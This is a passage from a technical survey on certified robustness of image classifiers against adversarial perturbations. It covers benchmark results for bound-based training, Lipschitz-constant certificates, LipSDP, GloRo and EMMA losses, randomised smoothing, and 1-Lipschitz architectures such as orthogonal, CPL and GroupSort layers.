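| IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 69.2% / 56.0% | 51.0% / 35.4% | 32.1% / 21.6% |
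| CROWN-IBP | *CTBENCH* | 67.6% / 57.1% | 48.3% / 32.6% | 28.4% / 22.1% |
| CROWN-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 76.3% / 60.9% | 52.5% / 34.4% | 30.8% / 22.2% |
| SABR | *CTBENCH* | 77.9% / 63.6% | 52.7% / 35.3% | 30.6% / 21.0% |
| SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | 80.2% / 64.4% | 56.1% / 34.3% | 42.1% / 27.4% |
| MTL-IBP | *CTBENCH* | 78.8% / 64.4% | 54.3% / 35.4% | 36.0% / 27.7% |
| MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.9% / 64.5% | 54.2% / 35.3% | 39.8% / 30.7% |
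| CC-IBP | De Palma | 79.8% / 63.5% | 54.1% / 34.9% | 41.3% / 26.5% |
| CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.6% / 64.4% | 55.2% / 35.1% | 43.9% / 27.6% |
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% | 40.1% / 28.2% |

The older methods gained a lot from the search. CROWN-IBP trailed MTL-IBP by 9.3 points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 in the original publications, but by only 3.6 points in the results of Kaulen and colleagues. Part of the reason is that later work had dropped the gradual shift from clean loss to bound loss, a step that matters for both IBP and CROWN-IBP. The search also qualifies the paradox of loose relaxations. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP did best when it kept a substantial share of the tighter bound until the end of training, while at 8/255 that share had to be close to zero.

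At radius 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, SABR gives the best networks when high clean accuracy is the priority, while MTL-IBP reaches the highest certified accuracy. Both far outperform IBP and CROWN-IBP on TinyImageNet, so the recent gains at small radii are real. At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined Pareto front of clean and certified accuracy, and they differ only modestly.

All these figures somewhat overestimate performance on new images, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings by accuracy on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues did the same so that their numbers would be comparable. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with settings chosen on held-out training images, the resulting fronts were almost always worse. Differences of less than half a point also mean little, since repeated runs with the same settings vary by about that much.

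By that standard, the certified accuracies in the 8/255 column don't distinguish the newest methods from plain IBP. Gowal and colleagues reached 32.0% with IBP in 2018, and the best ReLU network in the table reaches 35.8%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks are fundamentally limited at this radius, because networks with a built-in limit on their Lipschitz constant reach higher certified accuracy.

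## Lipschitz constants, margins and certified radii

The certificates described so far require tracking the perturbation ball through the whole network separately for each image. A Lipschitz constant is computed only once for the network. Certifying an image then takes one ordinary run of the network to find the margin, which is divided by a fixed number to give the certified radius.

A function F has Lipschitz constant L if every pair of inputs x and x′ satisfies

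‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Strictly, the Lipschitz constant is the smallest such L, but any larger number gives a valid but weaker certificate. The constant is global if the inequality holds for all pairs of inputs, and local if it holds only within some region, such as a ball around one image. For a function with a single output, the constant is the maximum size of its gradient. This size is the gradient's Euclidean length for ℓ2 distances, and the sum of the absolute values of its entries for ℓ∞ distances, because the attacker can then change every coordinate of the input at once.

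### The margin certificate

Let F(x) be the vector of class scores, with ℓ2 Lipschitz constant L, and let m be the margin of the predicted class y. Then no perturbation of Euclidean length below

m / (√2 L)

can change the prediction. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove this in a few lines:

1. A perturbation δ changes the scores by some vector d, whose length is at most L‖δ‖.
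2. The lead of class y over a rival i changes by dᵧ − dᵢ, so it shrinks by at most |dᵧ| + |dᵢ|.
3. If the squares of two numbers add up to at most r², their absolute values add up to at most √2 r. The lead therefore shrinks by at most √2 L‖δ‖.
4. The lead was at least m, so it stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is below m/(√2 L).

The √2 comes from the attacker's best use of a limited change in the scores. Lowering only the correct score or raising only the rival's by L‖δ‖ narrows the gap by L‖δ‖. Lowering the correct score and raising the rival's by L‖δ‖/√2 each has the same Euclidean length but narrows the gap by √2 L‖δ‖.

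For an ℓp norm on both inputs and scores, Brau and colleagues replace √2 with 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The factor is 2 in the ℓ∞ norm, where every score can change by the full L‖δ‖, and 1 in the ℓ1 norm, where the absolute changes in the two scores sum to at most L‖δ‖.

The factor disappears when the verifier bounds the margin itself. Let Kᵢ be the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the score of y and the score of rival i. The certified radius is then the smallest value of (Fᵧ − Fᵢ)/Kᵢ over all rivals. Step 3 shows that Kᵢ is never more than √2 L, so this radius is at least as large as the previous one. If the network ends in a linear layer with a weight vector w for each class, a valid choice is

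Kᵢ = ‖wᵧ − wᵢ‖ × (Lipschitz constant of all earlier layers)

For example, a two-class network could output the scores (m, 0) or (m/2, −m/2) and make the same predictions. Suppose the margin m has Lipschitz constant 2 and equals 2.5 at some input. In the first form, L is 2 and the √2 formula certifies a radius of 0.88. In the second, L is √2 and the formula certifies 1.25. Bounding the margin's Lipschitz constant directly gives a radius of 1.25 for both.

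### Multiplying the layers' constants

The simplest bound on L is the product of the layers' constants. If one layer stretches distances by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together stretch distances by at most 6. In the ℓ2 norm, a linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its matrix can lengthen a vector. The power method finds this factor by repeatedly applying the matrix and its transpose to a vector, which turns the vector towards the direction of greatest stretch. A ReLU has constant 1, and biases don't affect the bound.

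In the running example, the first layer has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a spectral norm of √2. The output weights (−1, −1) also have length √2, so the margin's Lipschitz constant is at most √2 × √2 = 2. The margin at the centre is 2.5, which gives a certified ℓ2 radius of 2.5 / 2 = 1.25. This radius is exact, because the decision boundary passes through (1.25, 0).

The same calculation is loose in the ℓ∞ norm. Each hidden neuron's input can change by 2 for each unit of perturbation, and the output adds two neurons, so the product is 4. The true constant is 2, because the absolute values of the gradient's entries sum to at most 2. The product certifies a radius of 0.625, the same as interval bounds gave and for the same reason. With the true constant, the radius would be 1.25, which is also exact.

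The looseness depends partly on the norm used for the hidden layer. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines constants with one norm for the input and another for the output. Suppose we measure the input in the ℓ∞ norm and the hidden layer by the sum of its absolute values. Since |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂| is always twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, the first layer's constant is 2. The output layer's constant is 1, so the product is the true value, 2. However, computing this mixed constant for a general matrix is NP-hard.

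The exact ℓ2 radius of 1.25 doesn't certify the ℓ∞ box of radius 1 either, although the network is robust on that box. An ℓ2 ball contains a box only if it contains the box's corners, and the corners of this box are √2, or about 1.41, from the centre. The ball therefore covers ℓ∞ radii only up to 1.25/√2, or about 0.88.

In deeper networks, the product bound is usually loose in the ℓ2 norm too, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. For example, one layer might double x₁ and halve x₂, and the next might halve x₁ and double x₂. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product bound is 4, but together they compute the identity, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. For ten such pairs, the bound is about a million, while the Lipschitz constant is still 1.

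### Local and global constants

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, used local constants to avoid this problem. Let Kᵢ(R) be the Lipschitz constant of the lead over rival i within a ball of radius R around the image. Their certified radius is

the largest value, over all R, of min( R, smallest (Fᵧ − Fᵢ)/Kᵢ(R) )

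The cap at R is necessary because Kᵢ(R) is valid only inside the ball of radius R. A larger R raises the cap but may also raise Kᵢ(R), so binary search is used to look for the best R. For a linear classifier, the certified radius is exact.

The running example shows the advantage at the input (0, 2), where the margin is 0.5. The second ReLU is off there and stays off within a distance of 1.41, so the local constant is √2 instead of 2. The local constant certifies a radius of 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, which is the exact distance to the decision boundary. The global constant certifies only 0.25.

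Hein and Andriushchenko compared global and local Lipschitz constants on networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons. The radius obtained from the global constant averaged between 13% and 69% of the radius from the local one, depending on the dataset and training method. They concluded that global constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks. They argued that an ideal classifier's scores would be nearly constant within each class and change steeply between classes, and that these steep regions would determine the global constant. Their training method therefore penalised differences between the gradients of the class scores at the training images, and did not limit the global constant.

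A robust classifier's scores don't need steep zones. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) proved that if local Lipschitz constants certify a finite set of points at radius ε, another classifier certifies the same points, with the same predictions, using only its global constant. In the two-class proof, certified points with different predictions must be more than 2ε apart, because otherwise their ε-balls would meet. The new classifier labels each input by its nearest certified point, and its score is the distance to the resulting boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score has global Lipschitz constant 1. Any boundary point is equally far from the nearest certified point of each class. If it were within ε of one certified point, it would also be within ε of one from the other class, and the two would be at most 2ε apart. Every certified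 point therefore lies more than ε from the boundary, so the global constant certifies it.

The theorem removes the objection in principle, but it covers only a finite set of points and doesn't show that gradient descent can find such a network or that the network would do well on new images. In practice, the product bound was a much bigger obstacle than the difference between global and local constants.

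### Lipschitz-margin training

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured these sources of looseness separately in 2018. For an MNIST network, they compared the product bound with the steepest gradient they could find anywhere, then with the steepest gradient they found near each image, and then with the smallest adversarial perturbation they found. The table shows the factor lost at each step. These factors are estimates, because a search may miss a steeper gradient or a smaller perturbation.

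| Source of looseness | Ordinary training | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound instead of the true global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Global constant instead of the local one | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Local certificate instead of the actual distance to an adversarial example | 1.82 | 1.15 |

Lipschitz-margin training adds √2 εL to the score of every wrong class before computing the usual cross-entropy loss. The network can then reach a low loss only if the correct class outscores the others by enough to certify a radius of ε. Because L, the product bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, depends on the weights, gradient descent lowers L as well as raising the margin. One step of the power method per training step is enough to track L, and takes about as much computation as adding one image to each batch. If ε is too large, the network cannot reach the required margin, and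 training ruins it by pushing it towards a constant function.

On MNIST, this raised the median certified ℓ2 radius from 0.012 to 1.02. The median adversarial perturbation found for the ordinary network had length 0.97, so on half the test images the new network was provably safe at a distance where the ordinary one typically failed. The improvement was smaller on a 16-layer network for house numbers. Half of the test images had a certified radius above 0.029, and clean accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.4%. Accuracy under an attack of length 0.5 was 55.1%, compared with 21.0% for the ordinary network.

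### LipSDP

A ReLU network is linear wherever the pattern of active neurons stays the same, so its exact Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient norm among all the patterns that occur. There can be too many patterns to check, and Aladin Virmaux and Kevin Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even for networks with two layers.

LipSDP is a compromise that Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed. It uses the fact that the slope of a ReLU between any two points lies between 0 and 1. If Δz is the difference between two inputs to a ReLU and Δy is the difference between its outputs, then

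Δy(Δz − Δy) ≥ 0

The semidefinite relaxation described earlier uses a similar quadratic expression for a single input. This one compares two inputs, so it holds across the whole input space and gives a global Lipschitz constant.

The method gives each neuron a multiplier λ of at least 0 and looks for the smallest ρ such that

‖ΔF‖² + 2 Σ λ Δy(Δz − Δy) ≤ ρ‖Δx‖²

for all values of Δx and the Δys. The sum is never negative for a real network, so √ρ is a valid Lipschitz constant. Both sides are quadratic, which makes finding the best λ and ρ a semidefinite program.

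The function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows what LipSDP gains. Its constant is 1, but the product of its layers' constants is √2 × √2 = 2. With both multipliers set to 1, the left-hand side is

(Δy₁ + Δy₂)² + 2Δy₁(Δx − Δy₁) + 2Δy₂(−Δx − Δy₂) = Δx² − (Δy₁ − Δy₂ − Δx)²

which is at most Δx². Hence ρ = 1, and the bound is exact. The slope constraints establish that when x rises, the first neuron can only rise and the second can only fall, so their changes never add up. The product of spectral norms misses this. LipSDP has blind spots of its own, though. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is simply x, with constant 1, but LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron gives 2, because nothing in the constraints rules out both neurons having slope 1 at the same time.

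On MNIST networks with five hidden layers, this version gave tighter bounds than the two earlier methods that could handle that depth. It took about 12 minutes for a single hidden layer of 3,000 neurons. It took about as long for a network with 500 layers and 50,000 neurons, but only because Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into five-layer pieces and multiplied the pieces' constants, which brings back some of the product bound's looseness. The method is fast enough for a finished network of moderate size but far too slow to repeat at every training step. Most work on large classifiers therefore keeps the product bound and trains or designs the network so that the product is small.

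### Losses that enlarge the certified radius

The certified radius depends on the margin relative to L, so a small L alone isn't enough for a useful certificate. For example, dividing every score by ten divides both the margin and L by ten, which leaves the radius unchanged. The networks in the next section fix L at 1 by design, so their training has to raise the margins.

If two inputs with different predictions are a distance D apart, their certified radii add up to at most D, so the radii cannot all grow without limit. The loss function therefore determines which training images get a large radius at the expense of others.

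The hinge loss sets a target for the margin:

max(0, √2 Lε − m)

Here m is the margin of the true class. The loss is zero once an image is certified at radius ε, so that image no longer influences training.

A smoother alternative is cross-entropy with an offset and a temperature. It subtracts an offset s, typically √2 Lε, from the true class's score, divides all scores by a temperature t, and multiplies the resulting loss by t. With two classes the loss is

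t · log(1 + e^((s − m)/t))

As t approaches 0, this becomes the hinge loss. The temperature determines how much the loss still falls with increasing margin on images that already meet the target. For the running example at ℓ2 radius 1, bounding the margin directly gives s = 2, and m is 2.5. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is 0 for the hinge loss, −0.12 at t = 0.25, −0.38 at t = 1 and −0.47 at t = 4. Higher temperatures therefore favour larger radii, and Brau and colleagues report that they raise certified accuracy at large radii but reduce clean accuracy more.

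GloRo, the method of Leino and colleagues, makes certification part of classification by adding an extra "abstain" class. If j is the class with the highest score, the extra score is

F⊥ = max over i ≠ j of (Fᵢ + εKᵢ)

where Kᵢ bounds the Lipschitz constant of Fⱼ − Fᵢ. This is the highest score that any rival could reach, relative to class j, within the ball. If Fⱼ is still higher, no rival can overtake it and the prediction is certified. Otherwise the network abstains. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy on the enlarged list of classes, and "abstain" is never the right answer. A correct but uncertified prediction therefore counts as a mistake, which the network can fix by increasing its margin or reducing its Lipschitz constant.

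The table compares methods on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radius 36/255. The local-constant method is by Sungyoon Lee, Jaewook Lee and Saerom Park. The dual-network row reports the faster version of Wong and Kolter's method.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy | Time to certify the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.7% | 31.9% | 0.0% | – |
| Dual network | 60.1% | 56.2% | 50.9% | 42 minutes |
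| Local Lipschitz constants | 65.7% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 5.8 seconds |
| GloRo | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% | 0.4 seconds |
| Randomised smoothing (probabilistic) | 74.1% | – | 64.2% | 10 hours |

GloRo used a global constant and still beat the method that used local constants, contrary to what Hein and Andriushchenko had expected for deep networks. Part of its lead came from replacing ReLU with MinMax, an activation that sorts neurons in pairs, but even with ReLU, GloRo matched or beat both deterministic rivals. Its product bound was somewhat loose, at 15.8, while the steepest gradient that Leino and colleagues found was 11.0. If 11.0 were the true constant, the same network would have a certified accuracy of about 64%.

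GloRo's extra score depends only on the most threatening rival class, which becomes a problem when there are many classes. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) found that during the first 100 passes over TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the highest-scoring rival changed between consecutive passes for more than 30% of images, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. When training pushes one rival away, another takes its place, and some of the earlier progress may be lost.

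Their loss, EMMA, acts on every rival class at once, with a separate target radius for each. It computes κᵢ = (Fᵧ − Fᵢ)/Kᵢ, the radius at which the network currently certifies the true class y against rival i. It then limits κᵢ to between 0 and ε, multiplies it by Kᵢ and adds the result to the rival's score before computing cross-entropy. The table compares EMMA with a fixed shift of εKᵢ = 1 for every rival when the true class has a score of 3, every Kᵢ is 2 and ε is 0.5.

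| Rival's score | Current radius κ | Score after the fixed shift | Score after EMMA's shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | −0.1 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 2.4 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When a rival class scores higher than the correct class, EMMA trains only for correct classification. When the rival scores lower but the network is not yet certified against it, EMMA raises the rival's score to a tie, so that training keeps pushing the two scores apart. It applies the full shift only once the network has reached radius ε. Backpropagation must treat κᵢ as a constant, because otherwise the rival's own score would cancel out and have no gradient.

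The gains over GloRo's best earlier loss were modest. On Hu and colleagues' architecture, certified accuracy rose from 66.2% to 66.3% on CIFAR-10, from 37.3% to 37.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 28.8% to 30.3% on TinyImageNet. This fits the explanation that the problem grows with the number of classes, though on a plain convolutional network the gain was slightly larger on CIFAR-100 than on TinyImageNet.

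Ordinary cross-entropy keeps rewarding larger margins on images that the network already certifies easily, even though this can't raise certified accuracy at the target radius. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) addresses this with logit annealing. As Brau and colleagues describe it, the annealing loss reduces the reward once the margin is well beyond the target, which leaves more of the network's limited capacity for the remaining images.

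### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing obtains a Lipschitz function without constraining the network at all. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs an ordinary classifier on each and predicts the most frequent class. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of the two most frequent classes under this noise. Brau and colleagues explain the certificate in Lipschitz terms. If Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve, then Ψ⁻¹(p), as a function of the image, has ℓ2 Lipschitz constant 1/σ for every class. The difference between two such functions has a constant of at most 2/σ, so dividing the margin by this constant gives the certified radius:

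(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B))

For example, with σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.32. The Lipschitz constant depends only on the noise, so the method works with any classifier, however steep it is. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original classifier.

Nobody can compute p_A and p_B exactly for a large network, so the verifier estimates them, typically by running the network on 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with a 0.1% risk that a certificate is wrong. Sampling also limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ, because even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, the lower bound on p_A at that level of confidence is only 0.99993.

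In Leino and colleagues' comparison, smoothing certified about 6 percentage points more of the CIFAR-10 test set than GloRo but took roughly 90,000 times as long. On ImageNet, studies of smoothing usually evaluate only 500 of the 50,000 validation images because certification takes so much computation. Hu and colleagues evaluated all 50,000 with a Lipschitz bound in less than a minute.

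## Architectures built from 1-Lipschitz layers

Lipschitz-margin training and GloRo leave the weights unconstrained and lower the product bound through the loss. Another approach builds the network entirely from 1-Lipschitz layers, which never increase the distance between two inputs. The network's Lipschitz constant is then at most 1 whatever weights it learns, so the certified ℓ2 radius is at least the margin divided by √2. The certificates can still be poor if the layers shrink distances more than necessary, because the scores then barely vary and no loss function can produce large margins.

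### Why orthogonal weights help

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. The matrix is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm if its largest singular value is at most 1. A square matrix whose singular values all equal 1 is orthogonal (WᵀW = I) and preserves every ℓ2 distance.

The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has singular values 1.62 and 0.62, so it is not 1-Lipschitz and must be corrected. Spectral normalisation divides the whole matrix by 1.62. The almost-orthogonal layer (AOL), which Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert proposed in 2022, rescales each column separately. Orthogonalisation replaces the matrix with the nearest orthogonal one, here a rotation by 27 degrees. The last column of the table gives the true Lipschitz constant of applying the corrected matrix ten times.

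| Correction | Singular values | Product bound for ten layers | True constant of ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | 1 and 0.38 | 1 | 0.08 |
| AOL | 1 and 0.41 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Orthogonalisation | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

With spectral normalisation, the bound is 12 times too large, so the certified radii are 12 times too small. Each layer leaves one direction at full length, but the next layer shrinks it. A product of orthogonal matrices is itself orthogonal, so depth costs nothing. (The first layer of the running example is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, which is why the product bound gave its exact ℓ2 radius.)

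Ten copies of one matrix are an extreme case, and training can reduce the loss. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that AOL weights are nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

### Three places to impose the constraint

Brau and colleagues sort the methods by whether the constraint sits in the loss, in the network or in the optimiser.

Parseval networks, from a 2017 paper by Moustapha Cisse and colleagues, put it in the loss. They add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I. With a suitable step size, one gradient step on this penalty replaces W by

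W (I + ½(I − WᵀW))

which turns each singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. But the classification loss moves the weights again at every training step, and there is time for only a few corrections in between. The weights therefore end up close to orthogonal, with no strict limit on the Lipschitz constant.

Most later methods build the constraint into the way the weights are computed. Gradient descent adjusts unconstrained parameters θ, and a fixed formula turns them into weights Φ(θ) that make the layer 1-Lipschitz for every θ. The optimiser needs no changes, but every training step has to evaluate the formula and differentiate through it. After training, most methods can compute the weights once and store them.

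The third option keeps ordinary weights and changes the optimiser. It starts from orthogonal matrices and makes only updates that keep them orthogonal. For a 2 × 2 rotation, this means changing the angle instead of the four entries. In general, the optimiser removes the part of the gradient that would change lengths, then multiplies the weights by a small rotation in the remaining direction.

### How the main layers work

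Several formulas build an orthogonal matrix from a skew-symmetric matrix A, one with Aᵀ = −A. Any square matrix θ gives such a matrix, A = θ − θᵀ. Adding a tiny multiple of A to the identity gives a matrix that rotates vectors almost without changing their length, and the matrix exponential of A combines many of these small steps into an exact rotation. The Cayley transform uses a single matrix inverse instead. When θ has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the exponential gives a rotation by 57 degrees and the Cayley transform gives one by 90 degrees. Luo and colleagues note that the Cayley transform cannot produce an orthogonal matrix with eigenvalue −1, which rules out a half turn.

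| Layer | Weights, or whole layer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| BCOP (2019) | repeated steps of the Parseval type | many matrix products per training step |
| Cayley (2021) | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | a matrix inverse |
| SOC (2021) | I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … | several terms of the series |
| LOT (2022) | θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2) | a matrix square root |
| AOL (2022) | θD^(−1/2) | little, but the weights are only nearly orthogonal |
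| BRO (2025) | I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ | the inverse of a smaller matrix |
| CPL (2021) | x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b) | the power method, to find the norm ‖W‖ |
| SLL (2023) | x − 2θD⁻¹ ReLU(θᵀx + b) | little |
| Sandwich (2023) | Aᵀ ReLU(Bx + b), simplified | a Cayley transform that gives A and B together |

AOL's D is a diagonal matrix, and its i-th entry is the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ. The proof that this is enough uses only the inequality 2|ab| ≤ a² + b². Applied to every cross term in ‖θv‖², it gives

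‖θv‖² ≤ D₁v₁² + D₂v₂² + …

so dividing column i by √Dᵢ leaves a matrix that lengthens nothing. If the columns of θ are already perpendicular, there are no cross terms, and the result is exactly orthogonal.

BRO computes a reflection that reverses vectors in the span of θ's columns and leaves vectors perpendicular to them unchanged. A square, invertible θ would span the whole space and always give −I, so θ must have fewer columns than rows. This also reduces the computation needed for the inverse.

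CPL, the convex potential layer, comes from Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*. It belongs to the residual layers, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. The correction is a gradient-descent step on a convex function. Two balls rolling down a convex bowl never move apart, and the same holds for discrete steps if they are short enough. To check the step size, take two inputs that differ by Δx. As in LipSDP, the slope of each ReLU between the two inputs lies between 0 and 1. With these slopes in a diagonal matrix S, the outputs differ by

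(I − (2/‖W‖²) WᵀSW) Δx

The eigenvalues of WᵀSW lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so those of the matrix in brackets lie between −1 and 1. Since that matrix is also symmetric, it does not increase the length of any vector.

CPL tracks ‖W‖ during training the same way Lipschitz-margin training tracks its bound, and Meunier and colleagues run 100 steps of the power method before certifying. Their smallest network took 22 seconds per pass over CIFAR-10, compared with 31 for a Cayley network and 33 for a ten-layer SOC network. Their largest, with 120 convolutional layers, took 163 seconds and certified 64.4% of test images at ℓ2 radius 36/255, compared with 61.4% for Cayley and 62.7% for a 20-layer SOC network.

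The lead was much bigger under attack, with the smallest CPL network more than 10 percentage points more accurate than the ten-layer SOC network against PGD perturbations of length 0.8. Meunier and colleagues suspect that the true Lipschitz constant of a CPL network is well below 1, which would mean its certificates understate its robustness.

SLL replaces the power method with AOL's column sums, which give a valid bound without iteration. Sandwich layers also include the activation in the constraint, but they place it between two jointly constrained matrices and have no residual connection.

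### Convolutions

Image networks mostly use convolutions, which apply one small kernel at every position. The matrix for a convolution on the whole image is very large, and even a simple kernel can greatly reduce the norm of some images. For example, the kernel (½, ½) averages each pixel with its neighbour, so it maps any pattern that alternates between 1 and −1 to zero.

The Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, is one way to control this. It preserves ℓ2 lengths up to a fixed scale and splits a convolution that wraps around at the edges into a separate small matrix for each wave frequency. These matrices only mix the channels, which are the parallel feature maps that a layer computes. The convolution is 1-Lipschitz exactly when all these matrices are, so Cayley, LOT and BRO apply their formulas to each frequency's matrix. Converting the result back would produce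 a kernel as large as the image, so these layers transform every input to frequencies and back, even after training.

BCOP, AOL and SOC work on the kernel directly. BCOP composes a k × k convolution from pieces made from 2k − 1 orthogonalised matrices. AOL extends its sums to all the offsets at which two copies of the kernel overlap. BCOP and AOL can both store the finished kernel and run an ordinary convolution. SOC applies its series to the input, with one convolution per term, so each extra term also slows the finished network.

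### What ReLU wastes

ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but it maps every negative number to 0 and so erases the distances between them. At the input (−5, 0), both ReLUs of the running example are off and the margin is 2.5, the same as at the centre. The Lipschitz constant is 2, so the certified radius is 1.25, although the decision boundary is 5.3 away.

For two classes, the ideal score is the signed distance to the decision boundary, as in Leino and colleagues' proof. Its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, so the certificate is exact. A network can approach this score only if its activations don't shorten gradients.

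The ReLU network for |x| from the LipSDP example shows the difference. Dividing each of its two layers by its norm, √2, makes both layers 1-Lipschitz, but the network then computes ½|x|, which halves every certified radius. Cem Anil, James Lucas and Roger Grosse showed in 2019 that no stack of ReLUs and linear layers with norm at most 1 can compute |x| with its full slope.

They proposed GroupSort instead, which divides the neurons of a layer into groups and sorts the values in each group. Sorting only changes the order of the values, so it preserves the vector's length. MinMax is the version with groups of two. With MinMax, a network can compute |x| exactly using linear layers of norm 1. The first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2, MinMax sorts this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and output weights of (1, −1)/√2 give |x|.

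The residual layers avoid ReLU's defect in another way. With a single input, W = 1 and b = 0, a CPL layer computes x − 2 ReLU(x) = −|x|. With two inputs, W = (−1, 1)/√2 and b = 0, it outputs the larger input and the smaller one, so MinMax is a CPL layer with one hidden neuron.

### Which functions these networks can approximate

Anil, Lucas and Grosse used a restricted version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result on approximation, to study whether networks made of 1-Lipschitz layers can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. Under this theorem, a family of 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded, closed region as closely as desired if it meets two conditions. First, the family must contain the maximum and the minimum of any two of its members. Second, for any two points and any two values that differ by no more than the distance between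 the points, some member must take those values at those points. The proof finds members that match the target function at pairs of points, then combines them using maxima and minima.

GroupSort networks with suitable norm constraints have both properties. But the theorem constrains the weights in the ℓ∞ norm, and Brau and colleagues point out that it doesn't carry over directly to the ℓ2 norm, which most certificates use.

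Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, proved an ℓ2 result for ReLU networks with CPL-type residual layers. Every piecewise linear function is a maximum of minima of linear functions, and the residual layers can compute maxima and minima exactly. Their first theorem doesn't cover these networks as usually built, because it requires only the network as a whole to be 1-Lipschitz and puts no limit on the map that feeds the input into the first layer. The construction stores all k linear pieces side by side, so the norm of the input map can be as large as √k, whereas existing networks limit it to 1.

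The second theorem removes the problem by computing the pieces one at a time. The network carries an unchanged copy of the input, a running maximum and a running minimum through every layer, so three more neurons per layer than there are inputs are enough at any depth. Every part has an explicit norm limit, but the design is new and needs extra linear maps between the residual layers. Both theorems cover only single-output networks, and neither estimates the depth a real classifier would need.

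### Networks for the ℓ∞ norm

Orthogonal matrices are of little use against ℓ∞ perturbations. A linear neuron is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm only if the absolute values of its weights sum to at most 1, which makes it a kind of weighted average. Bohang Zhang and colleagues proved in 2022 that networks of such neurons, with ReLU or another elementwise activation, cannot robustly represent some very simple Boolean functions.

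The OR function shows why. Its input is d switches, each 0 or 1, and the network must decide whether any are on. Turning on one switch moves the input by 1, so a classifier can be robust at every such input up to a radius of ½.

We start with all d switches off and, for each neuron, add up how much its output changes when each switch alone is turned on. For an input neuron this total is 1, since only its own switch affects it. Neither a weighted sum whose absolute weights add up to at most 1 nor a 1-Lipschitz activation can push the total above 1, so the final score's total is also at most 1, at any depth. At least one switch therefore changes the score by at most 1/d, yet the score must cross zero when that switch is turned on. One of the two inputs thus has a score of at most 1/(2d) in absolute value, which is also its certified radius. With 3,072 inputs, as on CIFAR-10, this limit is 1/6,144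 instead of ½.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, had already introduced a neuron that escapes this limit:

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b

An ℓ∞-distance neuron outputs the largest absolute difference between any coordinate of its input x and the corresponding stored value in w, plus a constant b. Moving x by ε in the ℓ∞ norm changes this distance by at most ε, so every neuron is 1-Lipschitz. A layer of any width is also 1-Lipschitz, because the ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest change among its neurons. This fails for ℓ2 distances, where the changes of many neurons add up. A network of ℓ∞-distance layers is therefore 1-Lipschitz, and its certified radius is half the margin between the top two outputs. A single neuron with w = 0 and b = −½ computes OR on binary inputs through the sign of its output, with a certified radius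 of ½, the largest possible.

MinMax networks also avoid this limitation, because each MinMax output depends on two neurons. But one MinMax layer can at most double the total in the argument above, so computing OR on 3,072 inputs at full radius takes at least 12 layers.

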